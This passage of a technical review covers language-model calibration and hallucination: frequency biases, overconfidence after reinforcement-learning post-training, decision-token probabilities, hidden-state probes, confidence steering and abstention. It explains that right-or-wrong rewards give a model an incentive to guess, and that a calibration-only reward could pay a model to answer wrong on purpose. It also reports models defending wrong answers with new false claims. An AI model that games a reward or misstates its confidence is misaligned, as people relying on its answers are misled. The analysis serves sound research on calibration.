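Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on only about 3% of the questions, but it had helped to write them. Ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of any model's errors. When the researchers included both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. The models could evidently compare the scientists but often failed to retrieve the decisive fact when they needed it.

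Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem in which the odds of the wrong answer against the right one depend on how often each association occurs in the training text. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in frequency adds a bias toward the more common association. If the wrong association is 20 times as common, it adds 3 to the log-odds of the wrong answer (ln 20 = 3.0). If the evidence in the prompt then subtracts 1, the log-odds are 2 and the wrong answer has a probability of 88%.

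The theorem leaves out that last step. It assumes that the description does not change the relative odds of the two candidates, which amounts to setting Δ to zero. It then follows almost directly that the more common association wins. The researchers say they made this assumption to simplify the analysis, and that a large enough difference in frequency would still outweigh limited evidence. They could not measure the frequencies because the companies do not publish their training text.

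Their one indirect test rules out a simple preference for famous people. Such a preference would have caused more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, as measured by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, but every model made fewer errors in those cases. With less reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% otherwise. Any bias must therefore come from specific associations, such as the link between a person and a prize, and nobody has measured how strong those are.

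The study also did not measure the confidence of Claude, GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek. It tested error detection only on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and another method based on repeated samples reached 0.58. Right and wrong answers therefore had similar scores, which would also happen if the model were unsure of both. The larger models' errors are good evidence that other associations can override facts a model knows, but they are not direct evidence of high confidence.

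### Events after the training data ends

If a country elects a new president after a model's training data ends, all the evidence in that data favours the predecessor, which resembles a strong bias. A model asked about a prize awarded after that date has no outdated answer to repeat and can only guess or refuse, which resembles a knowledge gap. The model can give a fluent wrong answer in either case.

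In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, 488 of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 95 of those 488 correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 246. Over all 784 questions, the average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The five wrong answers with the highest probabilities averaged about 0.95.

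As in the birthday example, an average over a whole sentence can hide a low probability for the fact itself. Refusals also scored highly, since they consist largely of stock phrases. The study is good evidence that average token probability fails to flag these errors, but it doesn't show whether the model assigned a high probability to the particular names and dates it gave.

The model's refusals did not track how likely it was to be wrong either. It got about two thirds of the obscure questions from before the cutoff wrong but refused none of them. It refused only questions about later events, and nearly all those questions named a year, so the date may have prompted the refusals. The answer keys for most of the later questions had not been verified, which could affect the number of wrong answers but not of refusals.

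### Why repeated sampling misses these errors

Repeated sampling measures how undecided a model is, and a biased model need not be undecided. For a one-token answer, the chance that ten samples all repeat a wrong answer depends only on that answer's probability:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that all ten samples repeat it |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

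Comparing sampled answers therefore catches errors that vary between samples but misses errors the model repeats. In the first paper by Simhi and colleagues, a method based on the variety of ten sampled answers missed more errors than first-token probability or an entropy measure did. In their later paper, methods based on certainty detected errors well overall but did much worse on confident ones. The weaker result on confident errors follows almost by definition, because the researchers used certainty to select them.

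Changing the prompt can work better than sampling repeatedly from one prompt, because it may also change the bias. In these two papers, the researchers chose known questions that the model answered correctly with the plain prompt, so every error on those questions disappears with that prompt. Comparing answers across differently worded prompts would expose such an error even if ten samples from one prompt all agreed. It would not help with a missing definition, which is absent however the user words the question.

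A second model helps only if it does not share the bias. Simhi and colleagues found that the overlap between two models' errors was only 9% to 16% on questions both models knew, so a second model would often disagree with the first one's mistake. On the invented vocabulary with missing definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Both had learned the same usual meanings, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right.

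Outside evidence can make a confidence score useful again. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with each answer. On contract questions without definitions, the score separated Jev's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Adding a short explanation drafted from the contract raised the AUROC to 0.87. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the AUROC may have risen partly because the remaining errors were easier to recognise.

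## How post-training and written reasoning change confidence

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can raise a model's answer probabilities without making its answers right more often. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For maths and multiple-choice questions, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this scoring gives a model an incentive to guess when unsure.

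### What a reward for right answers encourages

Suppose a model cannot tell a large set of two-option questions apart, and option A is right in 60% of them. If it picks A with probability p, then

average reward = 0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

Consider a question with two possible answers, where A is correct 60% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Picking A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and always picking A earns 0.60. Any increase in the probability of picking A raises the average reward, so training keeps widening the margin between the two answers instead of leaving A at a calibrated 60%.

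In pretraining, by contrast, the average cross-entropy loss on the same questions is lowest at p = 60%, where it is 0.67. At p = 99% it is 1.85, because the loss is so large on the questions where B is right.

Training pushes a model towards certainty less strongly on closer questions. If A is right in 51% of cases, raising the probability of answering A from 0 to 1 increases the expected reward by only 0.02, compared with 0.2 if A is right in 60% of cases. But the reward is still highest when the model always answers A, so a model trained until it fully maximised the reward would be as certain about near-ties as about clear cases.

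Splitting the probability between two correct responses earns the same reward as putting it all on one, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) overstate the case in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they say that every solution with the highest reward puts all its probability on one correct response. Certainty about a correct response is harmless on the question itself, but they argue that it causes trouble because such wide margins carry over to similar questions with different answers.

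In one paper, Qwen3-8B was trained on maths problems with GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On competition problems from 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as the calibration error from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper calls the confidence signal "predicted confidence". The values are too high for the probability of a complete written solution, so they probably refer to stated confidence or to an average over tokens.

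### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early example of post-training changing calibration, with plots for the same multiple-choice exam questions before and after. OpenAI grouped answer options A to D by the probability the model gave them and plotted how often the options in each group were right. Before post-training, the points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Afterwards, calibration was significantly worse.

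Lost knowledge probably does not explain the change, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of various professional and academic exams. The plots do not show which step of post-training caused the change. At the time, OpenAI was also using human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer and not only correct ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the agreement among 50 sampled answers for three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly miscalibrated, which suggests that the problem arose in this last step.

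Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining: the first two versions learned by minimising cross-entropy, which rewards correcting miscalibrated probabilities, whereas preference training does not. Three versions of one model are little evidence, but the researchers ran over 650 tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated, while assistants were often overconfident. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors in an assistant version of Mistral, which fits this pattern.

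### The probability of the decision token

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered commonsense questions with four or five options, or classified messages as safe or unsafe. The paper measures confidence as the probability of the decision token, which is the letter or label the model gives as its answer.

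For each task, the researchers trained one version of the model with GRPO and another by minimising cross-entropy on the correct labels. The GRPO version wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the other answered without reasoning. Both were trained on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation. The other two tests contained only unfamiliar data. The table shows accuracy followed by ECE in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows results for the researchers' modified version of GRPO.

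| Test | Original | Direct labels | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 16.8 | 81.3%, 6.0 | 83.8%, 14.8 | 82.4%, 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 7.2 | 91.8%, 4.3 | 94.4%, 4.9 | 95.6%, 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 17.3 | 88.1%, 3.9 | 88.8%, 10.7 | 88.5%, 7.1 |
| XSTest (safe or unsafe) | 83.6%, 15.5 | 86.8%, 6.8 | 86.2%, 13.5 | 88.7%, 6.4 |

GRPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on every test, but decision probabilities stayed clustered near 1. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, average confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from about 97% to 99%. The ECE fell because accuracy moved closer to the already high confidence. Training on labels alone spread the probabilities over a wider range.

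The original models were already overconfident, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning created the overconfidence. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that a calibrated model would also end up overconfident, but they did not test one. The comparison with direct labels is also uneven because those models gave no reasoning. Their better calibration could come from the missing reasoning as much as from the training method.

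### When the text already contains the conclusion

If a model's reasoning ends with "so it must be B", the next token will almost certainly be B, whether or not the argument was sound. That token's probability mainly measures how well it fits the text before it.

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the original models, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model produces, so it had almost no examples of moderate confidence to strengthen.

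They also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The decision changed to match the substitutedText in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision evidently depended far more on the written reasoning than on the question.

This can hide an earlier near-tie. Suppose a problem contains an ambiguous phrase, and the model adopts one reading 60% of the time and the other 40%. The two readings lead to different answers, and the later steps follow easily from either. Every response then ends with about 99% probability on its own answer, although the model was close to a decision boundary when it chose the reading. Ten separate responses would show some of that uncertainty, because about four would reach the other answer. Kumaran and colleagues tried another way to recover a useful margin, which was to cut off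 Gemini's reasoning at 90% of its length.

Agreement between separately reasoned answers can also be a poorly calibrated measure of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up much less than 100% of the samples. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on school-level problems, but overconfident on harder ones. The researchers expect good calibration only if a model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation.

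When answer probabilities are all close to 1, the small differences between them may still help to rank answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the average probability of the answer tokens after reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, this measure was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.36) but still helped to separate correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.72). On maths problems its AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance, so the differences are not always informative.

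### A different target for the decision token

The modified GRPO leaves the reward for the reasoning unchanged and trains the decision token separately. The target for that token is 100% on the chosen answer if it is right and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The researchers chose equal probabilities because lowering the chosen answer's probability any further could make the final answer contradict the reasoning.

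This target reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. With C options and a share r of right answers, the probability that minimises the loss on the decision token is

best probability for the chosen answer = r + (1 − r) / C

On two-option questions where the model is right 60% of the time, this gives 80% confidence, which is still 20 points too high. At the 88.5% accuracy in the table for OpenAI Moderation, confidence would be about 6 points too high, a little below the measured ECE of 7.1.

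The change reduced ECE by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO across all models and tests. Accuracy changes ranged from a 2.7-point drop to a 2.4-point gain. Correcting confidence after training sometimes reduced ECE more. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, lowered the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter ordinary GRPO model from 10.7 to 4.1 on OpenAI Moderation and from 13.5 to 1.6 on XSTest. The study evaluates confidence only by calibration errors, so it does not show whether either method makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

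### Errors that build on earlier errors

A language model can defend a wrong answer with new false claims. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that often led them to give a wrong answer first and then justify it with at least one incorrect claim. When the researchers presented such claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Many of the false claims therefore came from committing to a wrong answer first rather than from missing knowledge.

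*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to associations between pieces of text, with wrong content already in the context strengthening the link to further wrong content.

More recent models show a related pattern in long factual texts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked individual claims against the web. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size.

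Part of that rise is arithmetic, because 74% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported even after a supported one, so its ratio could not exceed 1.35. But the absolute difference also grew. In the smallest model, the share of unsupported claims was 74% after a supported claim and about 80% after an unsupported one. In the largest of the four, the shares were 29% and about 50%. Larger models still made fewer unsupported claims overall.

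Confidence signals were weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for those that started a run of errors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy averaged 0.167 on the later claims and 0.255 on the first ones. The later claims were also more than twice as common (1,448 compared with 650). Next-token entropy rose when an unsupported claim began but fell by half within one token.

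Some subjects are harder than others, which would also make errors cluster. Chakrabarti found the same pattern when looking only at texts that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but one passage of a text can still be harder than the rest. An intervention provides stronger evidence. Chakrabarti altered the token probabilities between one unsupported claim and the next to reduce unusually large disagreements with a stronger model. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The method kept the average disagreement constant, but the stronger model's knowledge may still have removed some errors directly.

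### Phrases that go with high confidence

Certain phrases in written reasoning also predict confidence. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, gave nine models 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each model's reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. They used regression to find words and phrases that predicted this probability.

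In a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, "maybe", "perhaps" and "option" were associated with higher confidence, while phrases such as "double check" and "make mistake" were associated with lower confidence. Several of the phrases that predicted high confidence had no weight in a separate regression on accuracy, so they were not just signs of a correct answer. These associations may partly reflect the type of question, though. "Calculate", which was associated with lower confidence in a similar Llama model, is more likely to appear in a maths problem than in a reading test.

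The researchers tested whether the phrases cause high confidence by telling each model either to avoid or to use the five most strongly associated with high confidence. The table shows ECE and accuracy for four models.

| Model | Normal prompt | Avoiding the phrases | Using the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334, 62.7% | 0.318, 63.0% | 0.312, 61.6% |
| R1 Llama | 0.245, 62.0% | 0.079, 25.1% | 0.267, 48.8% |
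| Qwen3 | 0.198, 75.9% | 0.166, 82.6% | 0.167, 81.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285, 66.0% | 0.128, 65.4% | 0.132, 24.5% |

Avoiding the phrases lowered the ECE in seven of the nine models, and telling models to use them also lowered it in five. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using them should have raised the ECE. The extra instruction probably changed the reasoning in other ways.

The paper's abstract claims better calibration without a loss of performance, which is wrong for R1 Llama. The model's accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, and its ECE fell because its confidence dropped too. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.691 to 0.528. The phrases are useful predictors of confidence, but the experiment is weak evidence that removing them improves calibration.

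### Rewarding honest stated confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating its doubt. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a stated confidence q, and used

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.20 on average and stating 60% earns 0.36. In general, an honest report for an answer with probability p of being right earns p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

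With the Brier term alone and no correctness term, a model would earn more by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence (a reward of 0) than by giving an honest answer with 60% confidence (−0.24 on average). The same problem arises if the correctness term is kept but a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, because the honest answer then earns −0.07 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also warns that rewarding calibration alone may reduce accuracy, and finds that some reward schemes tend to produce overconfidence and others underconfidence.

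This reward still pushes the answer probability towards 100%, and the model expresses its doubt in its stated confidence instead. In the two-option example, always choosing the 60% option with honest confidence earns 0.36, while choosing it only 60% of the time earns 0.28.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, each with two, one or none of the relevant paragraphs. All figures below are based on stated confidence.

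| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) sum to 100%, and the AUROC is 0.50. The model apparently stated full confidence almost every time, even though the reward never depended on stated confidence. Adding the calibration term corrected most of this with little loss of accuracy.

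Reasoning about uncertainty also helped, but less than calibration training. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. Several reasoning models on LifeEval had good stated confidence, but written reasoning alone does not ensure it.

The ECE of 0.03 applies to questions like those in training, where a missing paragraph may be an easy sign that the model should be less confident. On the other tests, calibration error was much larger, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 100%. None of the tests varied how close two answers were.

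Later work disputes whether the combined reward preserves accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on competition maths compared with ordinary GRPO. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because reducing its confidence means making its most confident responses less likely, and those are also more often right. However, their derivation covers only changes in confidence, although higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

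Their own method rewards the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and each reward changes only its own part of the text. The confidence target also uses how many of the sampled answers to the same question were right, which is less noisy than a single result. On five maths tests, the method reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary GRPO. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead trains on the model's stated confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

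## Internal confidence, stated confidence and the decision to abstain

A model computes both its answer probability and its stated confidence from its hidden states, yet the two often disagree, and both can be high when the answer is wrong. If the hidden states contain better information about errors than either signal does, a developer could read that information directly or adjust the model so that its output reflects it.

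### Reading confidence from hidden states

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h:

prediction = w · h + constant

Researchers fit the weights w on questions for which they know the quantity, such as the model's stated confidence, and test the probe on other questions. For example, with weights of (0.5, 1) and a constant of 0.3, the probe predicts 0.7 from the hidden state (0.4, 0.2). Researchers usually measure success with R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the probe predicts. R² is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect probe. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

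Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 four-option factual questions. They measured confidence in two ways. The first, which they call calibrated confidence, was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The second was the confidence the model stated in a separate run, where it was shown its own answer and picked one of ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

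The hidden state just before the answer best predicted both calibrated confidence (R² = 0.58) and stated confidence (R² = 0.39) at layer 37. The two predictions were largely independent. Adding the hidden state to stated confidence as a predictor of calibrated confidence raised R² by 0.45, and adding it to calibrated confidence as a predictor of stated confidence raised R² by 0.27.

The first result partly follows from how the model works, because its remaining layers compute the options' logits from this same state. The second is more surprising, because the stated confidence came from a later run with a different prompt.

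The model's internal state predicted whether the answer was right no better than calibrated confidence did (AUROC 0.59 compared with 0.62). The 0.59 may underestimate the information in the state, because each state contains 5,376 numbers and the researchers had only 1,000 questions. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, found hidden knowledge in smaller models, where a probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the output did.

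### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a stronger signal of accuracy in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which they tested on maths, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Their accuracy probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, a less noisy target than a single answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of answering correctly.

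The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so the probes' directions were close to unrelated.

Perpendicular weights can still produce correlated predictions. If two numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first could make the same predictions as a probe that uses only the second, even though their weights would be perpendicular. The cosine between the weights is therefore weaker evidence of two separate signals than a low correlation between the predictions would be.

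Miao and Ungar also subtracted the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, and did the same for accuracy. When Qwen only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two differences reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and recommend asking for confidence in a separate run.

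Adding a multiple of the confidence difference to the hidden states, a technique called steering, changed what the models stated. These are the average stated confidences on TriviaQA:

| Model | Strongest downward steering | No steering | Strongest upward steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.5% | 56.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 48.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.5% | 60.6% | 67.8% |

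Miao and Ungar combine the two findings by using the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of a right answer, then steering the stated confidence to match. They report that this improves calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. The improvement depends on information from the probe, which must be trained on questions with known answers. A developer who has the probe could display its estimate directly, so steering is useful mainly when the confidence has to appear in the model's own text. Miao and Ungar compare their method with other forms of stated confidence, so their result does not show that the hidden states contain more information about errors than the answer probabilities do.

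Stated confidence is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that its expected calibration error averaged 0.287 in models trained to follow instructions and 0.191 in the pretrained versions. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise a model's stated confidence without bringing it closer to its answer probability.

### Recall and truth

A probe might predict accuracy by detecting whether the model has any relevant information, which would not help when that information is misleading. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mostly reveal whether the model has relevant information. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in text, and this association can lead a model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. The model retrieves "Chicago" in much the same way as it would retrieve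 a correct answer.

In one study, researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated.

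Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. After refusal training, a model refused 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones.

An overall score can hide this weakness, because associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.6 on them and 0.9 on the rest would score 0.85 overall. Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, which people probably ask about often. For those subjects, these errors made up 14% of all answers and about 29% of errors.

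Part of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if the subject's name influenced it as strongly as it influences a typical correct answer. They acknowledge this for the blocking test. They also disrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers. This result is better evidence because they did not use it to sort the errors.

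### Checking an answer after giving it

A finished answer gives a model something new to evaluate, and people often recognise that an answer is wrong even when they can't recall the right one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again.

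Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected about a third of its errors. A second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Stated confidence and answer probability were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.74 and 0.76). Among wrong answers alone, however, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would later reject (AUROC 0.74), while answer probability was no better than chance (0.48). Stated confidence evidently shares something with the later check that answer probability does not, plausibly because stating confidence and checking an answer both involve judging a complete answer.

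A probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer predicted the verdict even better. Among wrong answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of output signals. But predicting the verdict is different from detecting an error, because Gemma's verdict on a wrong answer was usually "yes". Over all questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct.

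When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Output signals could not predict which changes would succeed, but the probe had some success, with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The hidden state may therefore contain some information about whether the model can find the right answer, though in Gemma the signal is too weak to be very useful.

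The researchers tested whether the line-break state affects the verdict by replacing the answer's tokens with average values, which reduced d′ for detecting errors from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original line-break state at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89. Removing that state alone had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries much of the same information. The model can therefore use the line-break state to detect errors but doesn't depend on it.

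On TriviaQA, Gemma's stated confidence was higher for the correct answers it endorsed than for the wrong ones. The reverse was true on MNLI, a natural-language inference task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kumaran and colleagues analysed only the neutral cases, because Gemma almost never changed its answer on the others. Its stated confidence averaged 0.614 on the wrong answers it endorsed and 0.566 on the correct ones. Whether a sentence follows from another can be debatable, so some of the endorsed errors may be reasonable readings, but confidence was still a poor guide to the official labels.

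### A second decision boundary

A model that is allowed to decline a question has a second decision boundary, which separates answering from abstaining. Its position depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

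This is positive when p is greater than t, so a model with calibrated confidence should answer only if that confidence exceeds t.

At t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering with 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and answering with 70% confidence loses 0.2. At exactly 75%, the average is zero, the same as abstaining.

On a question with two possible answers, 75% confidence corresponds to a margin of 1.10 (ln 3). A calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 75% confident should therefore abstain in a band on both sides of the first decision boundary, wherever the margin is below 1.10. An overconfident model needs a wider band. If its logits had to be divided by a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate them, the cutoff for the original margin would be 4.5.

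Small errors in locating the boundary lose few points. With t = 0.75, answering at a true probability of 74% loses only 0.04 points on average, while answering at 35% loses 1.6. The largest losses therefore come from answers that the model places above the threshold when their true probability is far below it.

Most tests mark answers as right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining, which corresponds to t = 0. The average score for answering is then p, so a guess can never do worse than abstaining. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and can only guess the rest. Guessing adds about 10 correct answers and raises its score from 60 to about 70. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same guesses would lower its score to about −20 (60 + 10 − 30 × 3).

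### Whether confidence drives abstention

In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option that let the model decline to answer. With only four options, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

The model's calibrated confidence from the first round predicted its abstentions better than the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant sources or the question's wording, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any of these. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analysed, even when the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence.

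Abstaining removed fewer errors than GPT-4o's confidence scores would predict. On the separate questions used for calibration, those scores had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores for right and wrong answers were roughly normal with equal spread, withholding the least confident 56.6% of answers would have raised accuracy to about 94%. The prompt may explain part of the gap. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, so the model may have used the fifth option to mean "none of these".

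To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average hidden states on 25 questions where its best answer led the abstention option by a wide margin and on 25 where the lead was narrow. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

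They attribute 67% of this effect to probability shifting from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model converts confidence into a decision. But a model that always picks the most probable option abstains exactly when that option is abstention. The steering direction and the probability shift are both defined by abstention's lead over the answers, so a strong effect on abstention is almost guaranteed. The experiment shows that hidden states in the middle layers control the choice between answering and abstaining. It is weaker evidence that the model bases this choice on how likely it is to be right. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%, so its abstentions did little to filter out errors.

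In the last experiment, the prompt gave an explicit threshold between 0% and 100% and told the model to abstain below it. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not treat the threshold as a probability on the same scale as its calibrated confidence. The fitted model puts the point at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent and ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should answer under any threshold below 80%, yet it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. This resembles Qwen's abstentions on the contrast images, which were far too frequent for the 60% threshold in its instructions.

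The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model abstained. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Models can follow an abstention threshold to some extent, but a developer would have to test each prompt and model.

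### Raising the penalty for errors

People usually have to infer a confidence threshold from the consequences of a mistake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do the same. The prompts offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

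As the penalty rose, the ten models' stated confidence barely changed. This is appropriate, because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. The models should have abstained more often, but they kept answering nearly every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to its stated confidence.

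| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
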